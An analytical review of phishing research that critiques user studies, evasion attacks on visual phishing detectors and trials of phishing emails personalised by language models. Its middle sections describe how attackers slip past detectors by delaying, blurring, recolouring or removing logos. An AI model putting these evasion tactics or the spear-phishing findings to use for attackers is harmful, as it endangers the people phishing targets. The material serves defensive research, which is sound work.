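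Another useful condition would be a genuine page with typos. People recognised 85% of the phishing pages with typos, but they might also reject a real bank's page if it contained the same mistakes. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports an email-sorting experiment in which additional suspicious cues made people more accurate on phishing emails but less accurate on legitimate ones. If webpages work the same way, typos make people more likely to answer "phishing" for any page, rather than better at telling fake pages from real ones.

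All these results also depend on which detector filters what users see. Hao and colleagues tested PhishIntention, which analyses logos, on 160 phishing pages whose code had been changed to evade a detector much like the one in the webpage study, and only 27% got through. A recognition rate measured on pages that evaded one detector may therefore cover pages that another detector would have blocked.

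## Surveys and experiments that do not mention phishing at first

People who know they are taking a phishing test look for phishing, which most victims aren't doing when they open a fake page. Some researchers therefore hide the purpose of a study, at least at the start. This brings participants closer to a victim's frame of mind, but it limits what researchers can ask, because a question about whether a page is genuine would reveal the purpose.

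### A survey about "website content"

In May 2023, Draganovic and colleagues advertised a "Website Content Perception Survey" on LinkedIn and other social media. They collected 126 responses in three weeks and did not pay respondents. Most respondents lived in Austria, Germany or Switzerland, 80% were aged 16 to 34, and 60% were heavily involved with IT at work or as a hobby.

Everyone saw the same 20 screenshots. Eighteen showed real phishing pages from late 2022, and the other two showed genuine pages from Airbnb and Zalando. The phishing pages had all scored between the two thresholds of the security company's detector, and the company's analysts had confirmed that they were phishing. The company runs this detector alongside other defences, so the pages had passed one component but not necessarily the whole system.

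Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand. The researchers avoided words such as "trust", "legitimate" and "phishing", and took a 4 or 5 to mean that the respondent believed the page was genuine. Respondents saw the pages again and explained any disagreement only after completing all 20 ratings, because asking for reasons straight away might have made them suspicious of the next page.

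The researchers had also judged how hard each fake was to recognise, and they put the hardest ones first. Five of the first seven pages were "hard", and none of the last eight were.

The 18 phishing pages had an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. The table shows three pages that the researchers examined more closely. Its last column covers only the 103 German-speaking respondents.

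| Page | Position | Difficulty, as judged by the researchers | Average rating | Rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram login | 1 | Hard | about 4.8 | 8% |
| Netflix | 10 | Moderate | about 4.5 | 16% |
| Netflix | 18 | Very easy | about 3 | 59% |

The fake Instagram page differed from the real one only in the style of its footer. The last Netflix page looked nothing like the real sign-up page, and people who doubted it wrote that the logo was wrong or that the page looked cheap and outdated.

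These ratings help the company decide which misses to fix first, since a page that nearly everyone accepts is more urgent than one that most people find odd. The overall average of 4 is much less informative, because the researchers hand-picked the 18 pages from several hundred, including both crude and convincing ones. Most pages in the full set were poorly made, so a random selection would probably have scored lower.

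### Easier pages or warier people?

Ratings fell as the survey went on. Draganovic and colleagues conclude that people become more suspicious as they see more pages, and recommend that future studies show each person only a few. That may well be true, but the pages also became easier to recognise. A respondent's rating can be written as

rating = page + position + respondent + chance

where "page" is how convincing the page is and "position" is the effect of everything the respondent has already seen. When everyone sees the pages in the same order, each page has only one position, so no analysis can separate the two effects. Draganovic and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

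They had a good reason for the fixed order, since an obvious fake near the start would have put people on guard for the rest of the survey. But a different random order for each person would have let them estimate how much an early fake affects later answers. They could also have randomised only the first page and analysed only the first answers, which no earlier page could have influenced. That would need many more people, because 126 respondents across 20 pages would give only about six first answers per page.

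Repeated brands may also cause suspicion. The survey contained three different Netflix pages, and by the third a respondent could work out that they probably weren't all current, even without thinking about phishing.

### A habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any survey statement. A respondent who chose "agree" every time would count as deceived by all 18 phishing pages. Researchers can detect this habit by including enough genuine pages. Someone who is deceived by the phishing pages but can still judge quality will rate the genuine pages higher than the poor imitations, while someone who always agrees will rate them all the same.

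Two genuine pages, Airbnb's and Zalando's, are too few for this. They appeared at positions 8 and 9, and the survey had no fake version of either to compare them with. Men also tended to doubt both, which suggests that a low rating did not always mean the respondent had spotted something wrong.

The last Netflix page bore no resemblance to the real one, yet 41% of the German-speaking respondents rated it 4 or 5. The neutral wording makes it impossible to tell whether they believed the page was real, agreed out of habit, or took the statement literally, since the page carried the name of a popular brand.

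Draganovic et al. also never asked respondents whether they had guessed what the survey was about, though they say this would have been a useful check. Their only evidence about the disguise is mildly reassuring and comes from a pilot with colleagues, who had not expected 18 of the 20 pages to be phishing. Some of them were embarrassed. At the end of the main survey, 27% of respondents said they would change some of their ratings, but by then respondents had spent about 15 minutes explaining what was wrong with the pages.

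The survey had no unaltered baseline either. All 18 phishing pages had got past the detector, so the results can't show whether such pages deceive people more or less often than phishing the detector blocks. They do show that some of the phishing that gets through looks fine to nearly everyone with no particular reason to doubt it.

### Experts and people who know the brand

Draganovic and colleagues compared the ratings of several groups. Higher ratings mean that people were more likely to accept the phishing pages.

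| Groups compared | Phishing pages | Average ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT experts / amateurs | All 18 | 3.98 / 4.27 | below 0.001 |
| IT experts / amateurs | First 4 | 4.46 / 4.56 | 0.26 |
| IT experts / amateurs | Last 10 | 3.65 / 4.10 | below 0.001 |
| Familiar / unfamiliar with the brand | All 18 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 0.004 |

"Experts" means people who described themselves as heavily involved with IT, not security professionals. They accepted the first pages about as readily as amateurs did but became more sceptical later. IT experience may help only when a page has visible flaws, or the experts may have guessed the purpose of the survey sooner. Because the pages appeared in a fixed order, either explanation is possible. Average ratings for the first four pages were also around 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for a difference between the groups.

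The p-values are too small because the tests treat every rating as independent, although each person gave 18. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m ratings from one person carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 18 ratings would be worth about four. The overall difference between experts and amateurs would still be statistically significant at that correlation, but not at 0.5.

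A more serious problem affects the conclusion by Draganovic and colleagues that knowing a brand makes people worse at recognising fakes of it. The best-known brands, such as Google and Instagram, appeared mainly at the start, where ratings were high, while the less familiar Yahoo and Uber appeared only in the second half. The survey's counts show that 45% of the "familiar" ratings came from the first seven pages, compared with 21% of the "unfamiliar" ones. Ratings averaged about 4.4 for those seven pages and 3.9 for the rest, so this imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.12 points, two thirds of the 0.18 they found. The neutral question could explain some of the remaining gap, because someone who has never used Uber might be less sure that it is a popular brand.

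Women gave the phishing pages higher ratings than men did (4.30 against 3.92), and people without a degree gave higher ratings than graduates (4.29 against 3.94). Each test covered only one characteristic, so these differences may partly reflect IT experience. Among respondents aged 16 to 34, 39 of 57 men counted as experts, compared with 19 of 41 women.

### Should participants know what the study is about?

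Draganovic and colleagues argue that phishing succeeds because people are distracted or don't expect it. Asking whether a page is legitimate makes people suspicious of every page, so the results no longer describe ordinary browsing. Yuan and colleagues, who told everyone in their 2024 experiment that it was about detecting phishing, reply that keeping participants uninformed "may lead to unreliable answers". The two groups share an author, Giovanni Apruzzese, and differ over which error is more acceptable.

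Yuan and colleagues do not explain why the answers would be unreliable, but the last Netflix page suggests that people may answer a different question when they don't know what researchers want to find out. The objection is therefore strong against this survey, but weaker against hiding the purpose in general, because researchers can observe what people do instead of asking them a vague question.

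Both designs can be reasonable, depending on what the researchers want to measure. Draganovic and colleagues wanted to know how many people a page would deceive in ordinary life, which is hard to estimate if participants have been warned. A warning matters less in the 2024 experiment, which mainly compared two groups given the same warning. Warned participants can still miss many phishing sites. In *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), participants asked to identify phishing websites caught only 53% of them.

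Researchers also disagree about what counts as telling participants that a study is about phishing. In their review of 17 earlier studies, Draganovic and colleagues list only two as definitely free of priming. One of these is *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Webpages?* (2017), whose participants had to judge whether webpages were legitimate. Draganovic and colleagues avoided that kind of question in their own survey because it would arouse suspicion. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) describes an email test designed to keep participants from becoming more suspicious than usual. An introductory page told them that the mix of legitimate and malicious messages was random, but they still had to label each of ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, which seems hard to do without looking for fraud.

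Studies of phishing emails hide their purpose better by giving participants something else to do. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants worked through an inbox to complete assigned tasks, and some of the other messages were phishing. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants played a fictitious person while researchers recorded how they dealt with links. The study description left out phishing, and participants learned the full purpose afterwards. In both studies, the researchers could watch how people handled the messages, so they didn't need a neutral question that people might misunderstand.

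Other researchers send test messages to people's real inboxes. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) recruited volunteers who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but didn't tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) didn't tell a company's employees about the study in advance, although they knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing. Both papers defend the deception by arguing that people behave differently when they know about such a test.

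The website survey gave respondents no task and no reason for being on a page. Draganovic and colleagues argue that letting people use context would be unfair because the detector doesn't have it. That is a fair way to compare people with software, but a real victim usually arrives through a message that has told them what to expect. In a closer equivalent of the inbox studies, participants would track a parcel or pay a bill with made-up account details, and researchers would record whether they entered the password on a fake page.

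### Pages that finish loading after the screenshot

A later study, again with Apruzzese among its authors, uses both approaches on the same participants to evaluate an attack based on timing. PhishIntention, a visual phishing detector, takes its screenshot of a page after two seconds. If the logo hasn't fully appeared by then, the detector may find no matching brand and let the page through, while a visitor who waits a little longer sees the complete page. When an attack alters the logo, visitors see the same flawed image that the software analyses. Here they eventually see an intact logo, so what matters is whether the slow loading makes them suspicious.

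Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026), in *I can't recognize (yet)*, tested two versions of this attack. In the first, called a curtain effect, an image appears gradually from top to bottom. In the second, it starts as coarse blocks and becomes sharper. They collected 991 recent phishing pages. PhishIntention detected 125 of these, and they used the 24 that still loaded properly on their own server. The table shows how many of the 24 each detector caught under the curtain effect, by how much of the logo was visible when the software took the screenshot. PhishLLM uses a language model to identify the brand, and VisualPhishNet compares the whole page instead of the logo.

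| Detector | No delay | 75% of logo visible | 50% visible | 25% visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 24 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Phishpedia | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| PhishLLM | 22 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| VisualPhishNet | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Delaying the logos lowered PhishIntention's detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the researchers had chosen only pages that it detected without the delay. It had missed 866 of the 991 pages in the whole collection even when logos were not delayed, because those pages imitated brands outside its list or were too recent. Across the whole collection, delayed logos could therefore have lowered its detection rate from 12.6% to zero at most.

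Some of the published rates are also wrong because they contradict the paper's own definition or detailed results. Yuan, Rado and colleagues define attack success as the increase in the share of pages that a detector misses. Phishpedia missed 7 of the 24 pages before the attack, so the success rate could be at most 71%, yet they report 100%. They also state that PhishLLM detected 30% of the pages when a quarter of the logo was visible, but their detailed results give 5 of 24, or 21%.

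VisualPhishNet caught slightly more pages when the logo was missing, sometimes for the wrong reason. For example, it flagged a fake Outlook page without its logo because the page resembled a PayPal page. This protection is fragile. Ten of the 24 pages had background images, and VisualPhishNet missed six of these when neither the logo nor the background appeared.

The blurred logos were less effective. Even with the coarsest blocks, PhishIntention still caught 9 of the 24 pages and PhishLLM caught 20.

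All of these counts assume the defender takes the screenshot at a particular stage of loading, because the researchers captured every stage separately. A real attacker would have to guess the timing. A defender could wait longer before taking the screenshot, but that would slow the search for new phishing sites, and attackers could respond with longer delays.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues also opened their delayed pages in Google Chrome and saw no warnings. They don't report doing the same with the original pages. Chrome might not have warned about those either, perhaps because all the pages were on a local server, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of the delay.

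As a defence, they built a browser extension that takes repeated screenshots and warns the user if a new logo appears. It gave a warning on 23 of the 24 pages. They acknowledge that it could also react to legitimate pages whose content changes, but they did not measure how often. Logos also load late on slow legitimate websites, and users might turn the extension off if it gave too many false alarms.

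### Before phishing was mentioned: comparing two videos

Yuan, Rado and colleagues recruited 250 people in the United States through Prolific and kept 247 after attention checks. Participants watched videos of pages loading, since a screenshot can't show a delay. They completed two tasks, always in the same order, and the researchers mentioned phishing only before the second.

In the first task, each participant watched five pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed a phishing page loading at normal speed, which the researchers set at one second. The other showed the same page with a logo that took two, three, four or five seconds to appear fully. Participants rated how similar the two loading processes were. They called 73% of the 1,235 pairs "similar" or "identical", and Yuan, Rado and colleagues conclude that people generally had difficulty noticing the attack.

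| Loading time of the slower video | Identical | Similar | Somewhat similar | Not similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 46% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 3 seconds | 41% | 34% | 18% | 7% |
| 4 seconds | 34% | 35% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 seconds | 38% | 30% | 23% | 9% |

The 73% figure includes "similar" ratings as cases where participants noticed no difference. But participants who chose "similar" when they could have chosen "identical" had probably seen a difference. About 40% of all ratings were "identical", so if only those count as not noticing, participants noticed a difference in about 60% of the pairs. The true share could lie between 27% and 60%, or outside that range, because participants never saw a pair in which both videos loaded at normal speed. Such pairs would have shown how often people see a difference when there isn't one.

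Yuan, Rado and colleagues write in their introduction that people generally notice something when elements take more than three seconds to load, but in their results they put the point at four seconds. The data don't support a sharp threshold at either point. Instead, people seem to notice the delay gradually more often as it gets longer. "Not similar" ratings rose from 3% to 7% between two and three seconds and from 7% to 12% between three and four, and both increases were statistically significant. At five seconds they fell back to 9%.

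The kind of effect made more difference than its length. Participants called 58–74% of the pairs identical when the logo started out blurred, depending on the delay, but only 31–40% when it appeared from top to bottom. The blur was therefore harder for people to notice, but it also failed more often against the detectors.

As with the paired logos, participants see both versions together, so they can notice a difference more easily than a real visitor could. The task also does not measure suspicion. Yuan, Rado and colleagues interpret the higher "not similar" ratings at four seconds as growing suspicion, although nobody had yet asked participants whether they trusted the page.

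How strange a delay seems also depends on what people are used to. Yuan, Rado and colleagues cite an average webpage loading time of 7.2 seconds, which would make a four-second logo unremarkable. But that average comes from an evaluation of Hungarian government websites, and they measured slightly less than one second for the popular brands in their own study.

### After the warning: rating trust

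Before the second task, participants learned that it concerned phishing and that phishing sites may manipulate how a page loads to evade detectors. They then watched 25 videos of pages imitating five other brands, in which the logo, background or both were delayed. For each video, they rated how much they would trust the page of a "well-known website" if it loaded this way. They chose "trust" or "somewhat trust" in 72% of the 6,175 judgements. The rate ranged from 83%, for a blurred logo with a two-second loading time, to 57%, when both the logo and background appeared gradually over five seconds, blurred at first.

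The wording of the question doesn't support Yuan, Rado and colleagues' conclusion that 72% of the pages deceived people. Participants had to imagine visiting a well-known website, so the question assumed that the site was genuine, which is what a phishing victim gets wrong. A person could sensibly answer that they would still trust their bank's website if it loaded slowly, and the study would count them as deceived.

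The warning was meant to create the worst conditions for the attacker. It drew attention to the loading process, but the question may have cancelled much of its effect by suggesting that the website was genuine. The 72% could therefore be too high an estimate of how many warned people would trust these pages.

There was also no baseline, because nobody rated the trustworthiness of a legitimate page or a page without a delay. The researchers had prepared one-second videos, but videos with loading times of two to five seconds account for all 6,175. If 75% of people would have trusted the same pages without a delay, the attack put off almost nobody, but if 95% would have, it put off nearly a quarter of the potential victims.

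Yuan, Rado and colleagues compare the result with 50%, which they describe as random guessing. But 50% is not a natural baseline for trust, because people who trusted every website would score 100% on this task, as would people who understood the question and didn't mind waiting.

Comparing shorter and longer delays is more useful. Across all conditions, trust fell from about 76% at two seconds to 73% at three, 71% at four and 68% at five. If trust also fell by about three percentage points between one and two seconds, it would have been about 79% with no added delay. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a short delay makes few people distrust a page. The effect of delay varied between conditions. Trust in pages with a blurred background was 79% at both two and five seconds, but trust in pages with both effects on both images fell from 72% to 57%.

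The 73% from the first task and the 72% from the second can't show whether the warning made a difference. The first figure is the share of video pairs that people found alike, and the second is the share of pages that they said they would trust. The tasks also used different brands, and the figures are close by coincidence. The task without the warning had to come first because people can't forget a warning. To measure the warning's effect, the researchers would have had to ask two randomly chosen groups the same trust question and warn only one of them.

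## Evidence from deployed detectors and real victims

People who rate a page in a study lose nothing if they misjudge it. Security companies, banks and employers hold records of what people did when they had something to lose, and of how criminals tried to get past deployed detectors. But researchers who use these records can't choose which attacks to observe, and the records omit attacks that nobody noticed.

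### How criminals confuse a commercial detector

Many laboratory attacks use a gradient, a calculation of how each small change to a sample would affect the classifier's score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals do the same. They first searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because few companies have a reason to publish how someone got past their defences.

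They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which consists of several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Draganovic and colleagues' figure of more than 9,000 misses in a month seems to come from this count. However, the detector had referred these pages to analysts, so they were not misses in the usual sense. The count also leaves out any phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless.

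Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to confuse the detector. The most common tactics were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12) or stretched it (11). Some pages combined several of these tactics. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

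Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that criminals prefer methods that take little effort, though they acknowledge they can't rule out that any particular page was made using gradients. The way they chose the pages favours this conclusion. An attack that worked completely would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. They also picked pages by eye, which works better for blurred logos than for changes designed to be invisible. Still, the 100 pages are good evidence that simple changes were enough to confuse a commercial detector.

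An attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to build a gradient attack. The evasion rate of a gradient attack therefore measures how vulnerable a detector is, but not how often criminals will exploit the weakness. Findings about how users respond to laboratory attacks may not carry over either, because those attacks often keep the change invisible, whereas most of these tactics alter something a visitor can see. Consistent with this difference, participants in Yuan and colleagues' experiment recognised real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. A user study of invisible changes would probably overestimate how many people real evasive pages deceive.

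### More than one classifier to beat

Laboratory tests also tend to isolate a single classifier. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth, which researchers usually attack, classifies the content of a post. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer blocked them, and an attack that needs thousands of test posts could fail at the first layer. The evasion rate of a content classifier alone therefore overstates how much spam would reach people.

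Query count, the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes, can also mislead. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors but looked the same in a browser. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners sent 320 queries and the fourth-placed team sent 9,982, but the fourth team had automated its queries and probably spent little human effort on them. The winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Elapsed days are also only a rough measure of work, because the winners deliberately waited to see how the others did.

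Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% dealt with image data and only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included experiments on a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs. Most of the phishing and malware studies discussed in earlier sections came after the period reviewed, so these figures don't describe the current state of the field.

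### Visual detectors on 451,514 phishing pages

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested research detectors on phishing pages that criminals had put online. The researchers started with 15.7 million web addresses that security companies, banks and others had reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023, of which their software could open 6.1 million. They grouped the screenshots by appearance, dropped error pages and small groups, and kept at most 1,000 pages from each remaining group so that a few common designs would not dominate. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

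The researchers retrained the detectors with the same updated collection of logos and screenshots. The table covers six of the seven detectors. Involution, PhishZoo, PhishIntention and Phishpedia look for known logos, while EMD and VisualPhishNet compare whole screenshots.

| Detector | Phishing detected, known brands | Phishing detected, all brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
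| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo has the highest detection rate across all brands only because it flags almost everything. It named the right brand for only a third of the known-brand phishing pages that it flagged. PhishIntention raised no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate pages, but these were monthly copies of only 100 websites, so its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. In a separate test on the genuine pages of 110 brands, it wrongly flagged three. PhishIntention checks domains against a list that lacked some genuine ones, including one belonging to the bank Santander.

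These rates give each page equal weight, however many people visited it. Limiting the number of pages per design overrepresents rare designs, and excluding small groups removes pages that criminals made for only a few targets. The tested detectors are also not commercial products, which usually work alongside blocklists and other checks.

### Evasion or an old logo?

Ji and colleagues inspected 1,000 misses from each of the six detectors. For Phishpedia, the most common visible cause was an outdated logo (19.4%), followed by a changed logo background (15.7%) and a missing logo (8.8%). Outdated logos were also the most common visible cause for PhishIntention (15.4%). A criminal who uses an old logo may be reusing old files, so a miss is not necessarily an evasion attack. The defender's list of logos can also be out of date. Adding newer logos to Phishpedia's list raised its detection rate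 for known brands from 74.5% to 88.0%.

In 445 of PhishIntention's 1,000 misses, the logo looked much like the genuine one. PhishIntention had located the logo correctly in 377 of these. The researchers then set aside pages that had failed its other checks, such as whether the page asks for a password. Only 28 pages remained, so most of these misses had little to do with the logo.

Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be designing logos to score just below the detection threshold, since most of the remaining similar-looking logos did. But any logo a detector misses must score below its threshold. For PhishZoo, the range they describe as just below runs from 0 to the threshold of 40, which includes every possible miss. For PhishIntention and Phishpedia, it runs from 0.60 to 0.83, wide enough to include many logos that differ only by accident.

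Their controlled test is more informative. They altered the logos in screenshots of 110 brands' genuine pages and paired the screenshots with lookalike web addresses. The table shows how many of these fakes each detector caught.

| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 68% |
| Removed | 1% | 11% |
| Blurred | 9% | 32% |
| Recoloured | 12% | 18% |
| Upper or lower case changed | 11% | 36% |
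| Small computed changes to pixels | 21% | 59% |

Crude changes did far more damage than computed ones, which supports the view that criminals don't need gradients. An attacker who tuned the computed changes to the complete detector might do better. An attacker using crude changes could also lose some victims who notice them. Ji and colleagues assume that users who don't look carefully will overlook the changes, but they did not test this with people.

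### Do attackers now use AI?

Low-effort tactics are attractive only as long as better ones take more effort, and AI has made convincing text easier to write. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of phishing written by language models, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. That figure depends on software recognising AI writing, and legitimate companies use AI to write emails too. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence that attackers use models to write emails, not that they run automated searches for versions that a filter will pass.

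The review also cites more than $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing involving language models in 2025. This is about 0.05% of the $20.877 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime that year. But victims rarely know how a criminal wrote a message, so the category probably misses most AI-written phishing. Another industry claim in the review is that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, compared with 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures match the results of a trial with 101 volunteers, so they should not be read as a measurement of criminals' success.

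### Counting people instead of pages

Detection rates count pages, but harm depends on how many people visit the pages that get through. If vᵢ is the number of visits to missed page i before anyone blocks it, and dᵢ is the share of visitors who become victims, then

victims = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

In this invented example, two detectors examine the same 1,000 phishing pages. Most pages get 20 visits, but a few belong to large campaigns and get 2,000 each. The example assumes that 7.42% of visitors become victims, the share that Oest and colleagues recorded.

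| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pages with 20 visits | 100 | 45 |
| Missed pages with 2,000 visits | 0 | 5 |
| All missed pages | 100 | 50 |
| Visits to missed pages | 2,000 | 10,900 |
| Victims | 148 | 809 |

Detector B misses half as many pages but exposes more than five times as many people. Traffic this uneven is realistic, since Oest and colleagues found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89.13% of victims. A detector that misses one of those campaigns can expose more people than one that misses hundreds of ordinary pages.

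Detection speed also affects how many people a detector protects. Oest and colleagues estimated that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from first to last victim, and browser warnings peaked about 16 hours after the first victim's visit. A test that checks only whether a detector eventually flags a page would count the page as caught even if most of its victims had already visited it.

False alarms need the same weighting. Wrongly blocking a bank's website interrupts every customer who tries to log in, while wrongly blocking a page with no visitors affects nobody. Suppose detector A interrupts 100,000 more legitimate visits than detector B, and each interruption wastes time worth $1. Detector A also prevents 661 more people from becoming victims, so it is the better choice if the average victim loses more than about $151. This calculation omits the risk that people who see many false warnings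 will start to ignore them.

### From a visit to a theft

Visits are the easiest of these quantities to observe. The method of Oest and colleagues relies on phishing pages that load images or tracking code directly from the genuine website. Pages built from ready-made phishing kits often do this, according to a talk at SecWeb, a workshop on web security. Each time someone opens such a page, the genuine company's server receives a request and can record the visit. The company can compare these visits with its own records of fraud.

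Phishers who copy all the files to their own server avoid this. The company could observe 39.1% of the known phishing domains that imitated it, and recorded 15.6 million page loads on them in a year. Dividing by 0.391 gives an estimate of 39.9 million page loads for all the known domains. This assumes that the unobserved sites were equally popular, but phishers who copy files more carefully may attract more or fewer visitors.

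Visit counts can overstate how many people were exposed, because security software opens suspicious links automatically. Submitted credentials are a closer measure of harm, but some visitors type invented passwords, and others submit the form several times. *The Anatomy of Deception* (2023) examines what victims entered during a large campaign against users of Meta's services, including their passwords, as well as when they entered it and how persistently they tried. Such data come from people who believed the page, or at least tried it, without a researcher asking them to.

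Many people who open a phishing email or click its link never enter any data. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails inside a large organisation. In one comparison, 684 people received emails written by a language model; 452 opened the email, 87 clicked the link and 35 entered data. Counting everyone who clicked as a victim would have overstated the number who entered data by a factor of about 2.5.

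Account takeovers and losses are harder to trace to a particular page. According to *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026), attackers got in with stolen or misused credentials in 30% of the intrusions in IBM's data and 22% of those in Verizon's. These are shares of known intrusions, so they don't measure how often a stolen password leads to one. The harm from a single missed email can also grow, because attackers use one compromised account to phish the victim's colleagues.

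### What the records leave out

Ji and colleagues' collection contains only reported phishing pages. Detection rates on reported phishing will be too high if pages that fool detectors also tend to escape reporting. Two separate lists can be used to roughly estimate how many pages are missing. Suppose one company finds 600 phishing pages, another finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The first company has found 60% of the second's pages. If it has also found 60% of all phishing pages, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 pages, so neither company found the other 200. But pages that evade one company's crawler probably evade the other's as well, which would make the true number higher.

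A detailed account of a detector's failures could also help attackers or embarrass the company that runs it, so researchers who depend on the company's data may have to leave out details. Some restrictions cover even harmless material. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) could not publish examples of the simulated phishing emails they studied because of the hospital's contract with the training company that supplied them. As a result, other researchers can't check how convincing the emails were.

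Data on losses are also incomplete. Oest and colleagues could connect visits to fraud at one company, but not to fraud on other sites where a victim had used the same password. Some victims never notice a theft, and others don't report it because they are embarrassed or expect no help. Reported losses are therefore usually better for comparing periods or types of crime than for estimating the total. Even these comparisons can mislead if people's willingness to report changes.

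### Simulated phishing in working inboxes

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by sending harmless phishing emails themselves, since they then know how many they sent and to whom. Organisations already do this as training, and employees who click the link see a page explaining the mistake.

Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who knew that tests took place but not when. Click rates varied much more with the message than with training. In an email about an Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8% in one about holiday policy. The average click rates of trained and untrained employees differed by only 1.7 percentage points. A change in click rates from one year to the next therefore means little unless the messages were equally convincing.

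A single month's click rate also understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

The security team had set the email system to let these messages bypass the real filter. In two of the months, a settings mistake left one group without this exemption, and the system quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. Those emails had almost no chance of reaching and deceiving an employee, however many people would have clicked if they had received them. The filter may have recognised features of the training company's messages, so a criminal's email with the same story might have been more likely to get through.

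Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large American university between 2016 and 2020. Their records cover 192,840 delivered emails, so they don't include data on filtering. Employees clicked in 12.5% of these emails. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20.0% clicked in the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not.

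Some of that gap exists because certain people are always more likely to click. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from a model that adjusts for lasting differences between employees. The higher one comes from a model that also reweights the data to account for each person's earlier clicks and reports, but may not remove all of the lasting differences. The true effect could lie outside this range. Neither estimate measures harm, but the study suggests that the damage from a missed email depends partly on who receives it.

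### Personalised emails from language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the trial with 101 volunteers, who expected marketing emails. Click rates were 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. Mail programs blocked the first versions of the ordinary phishing email, so the researchers revised it until every program they tested accepted it. The results therefore can't show how often unrevised phishing would have arrived.

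Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email, such as an invitation to a conference. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand. Other employees received one of two generic messages.

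| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated personalisation almost triples the click rate. Their comparison is too favourable to personalisation, because most people who received generic emails had no information online and could not have received a personalised one. They may also have used their accounts less. A better comparison group is the roughly 600 people in the trial who had information online but received generic emails. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the type of email and amount of information, and averaged about 5.9%. Compared with this group, personalisation raised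 the click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

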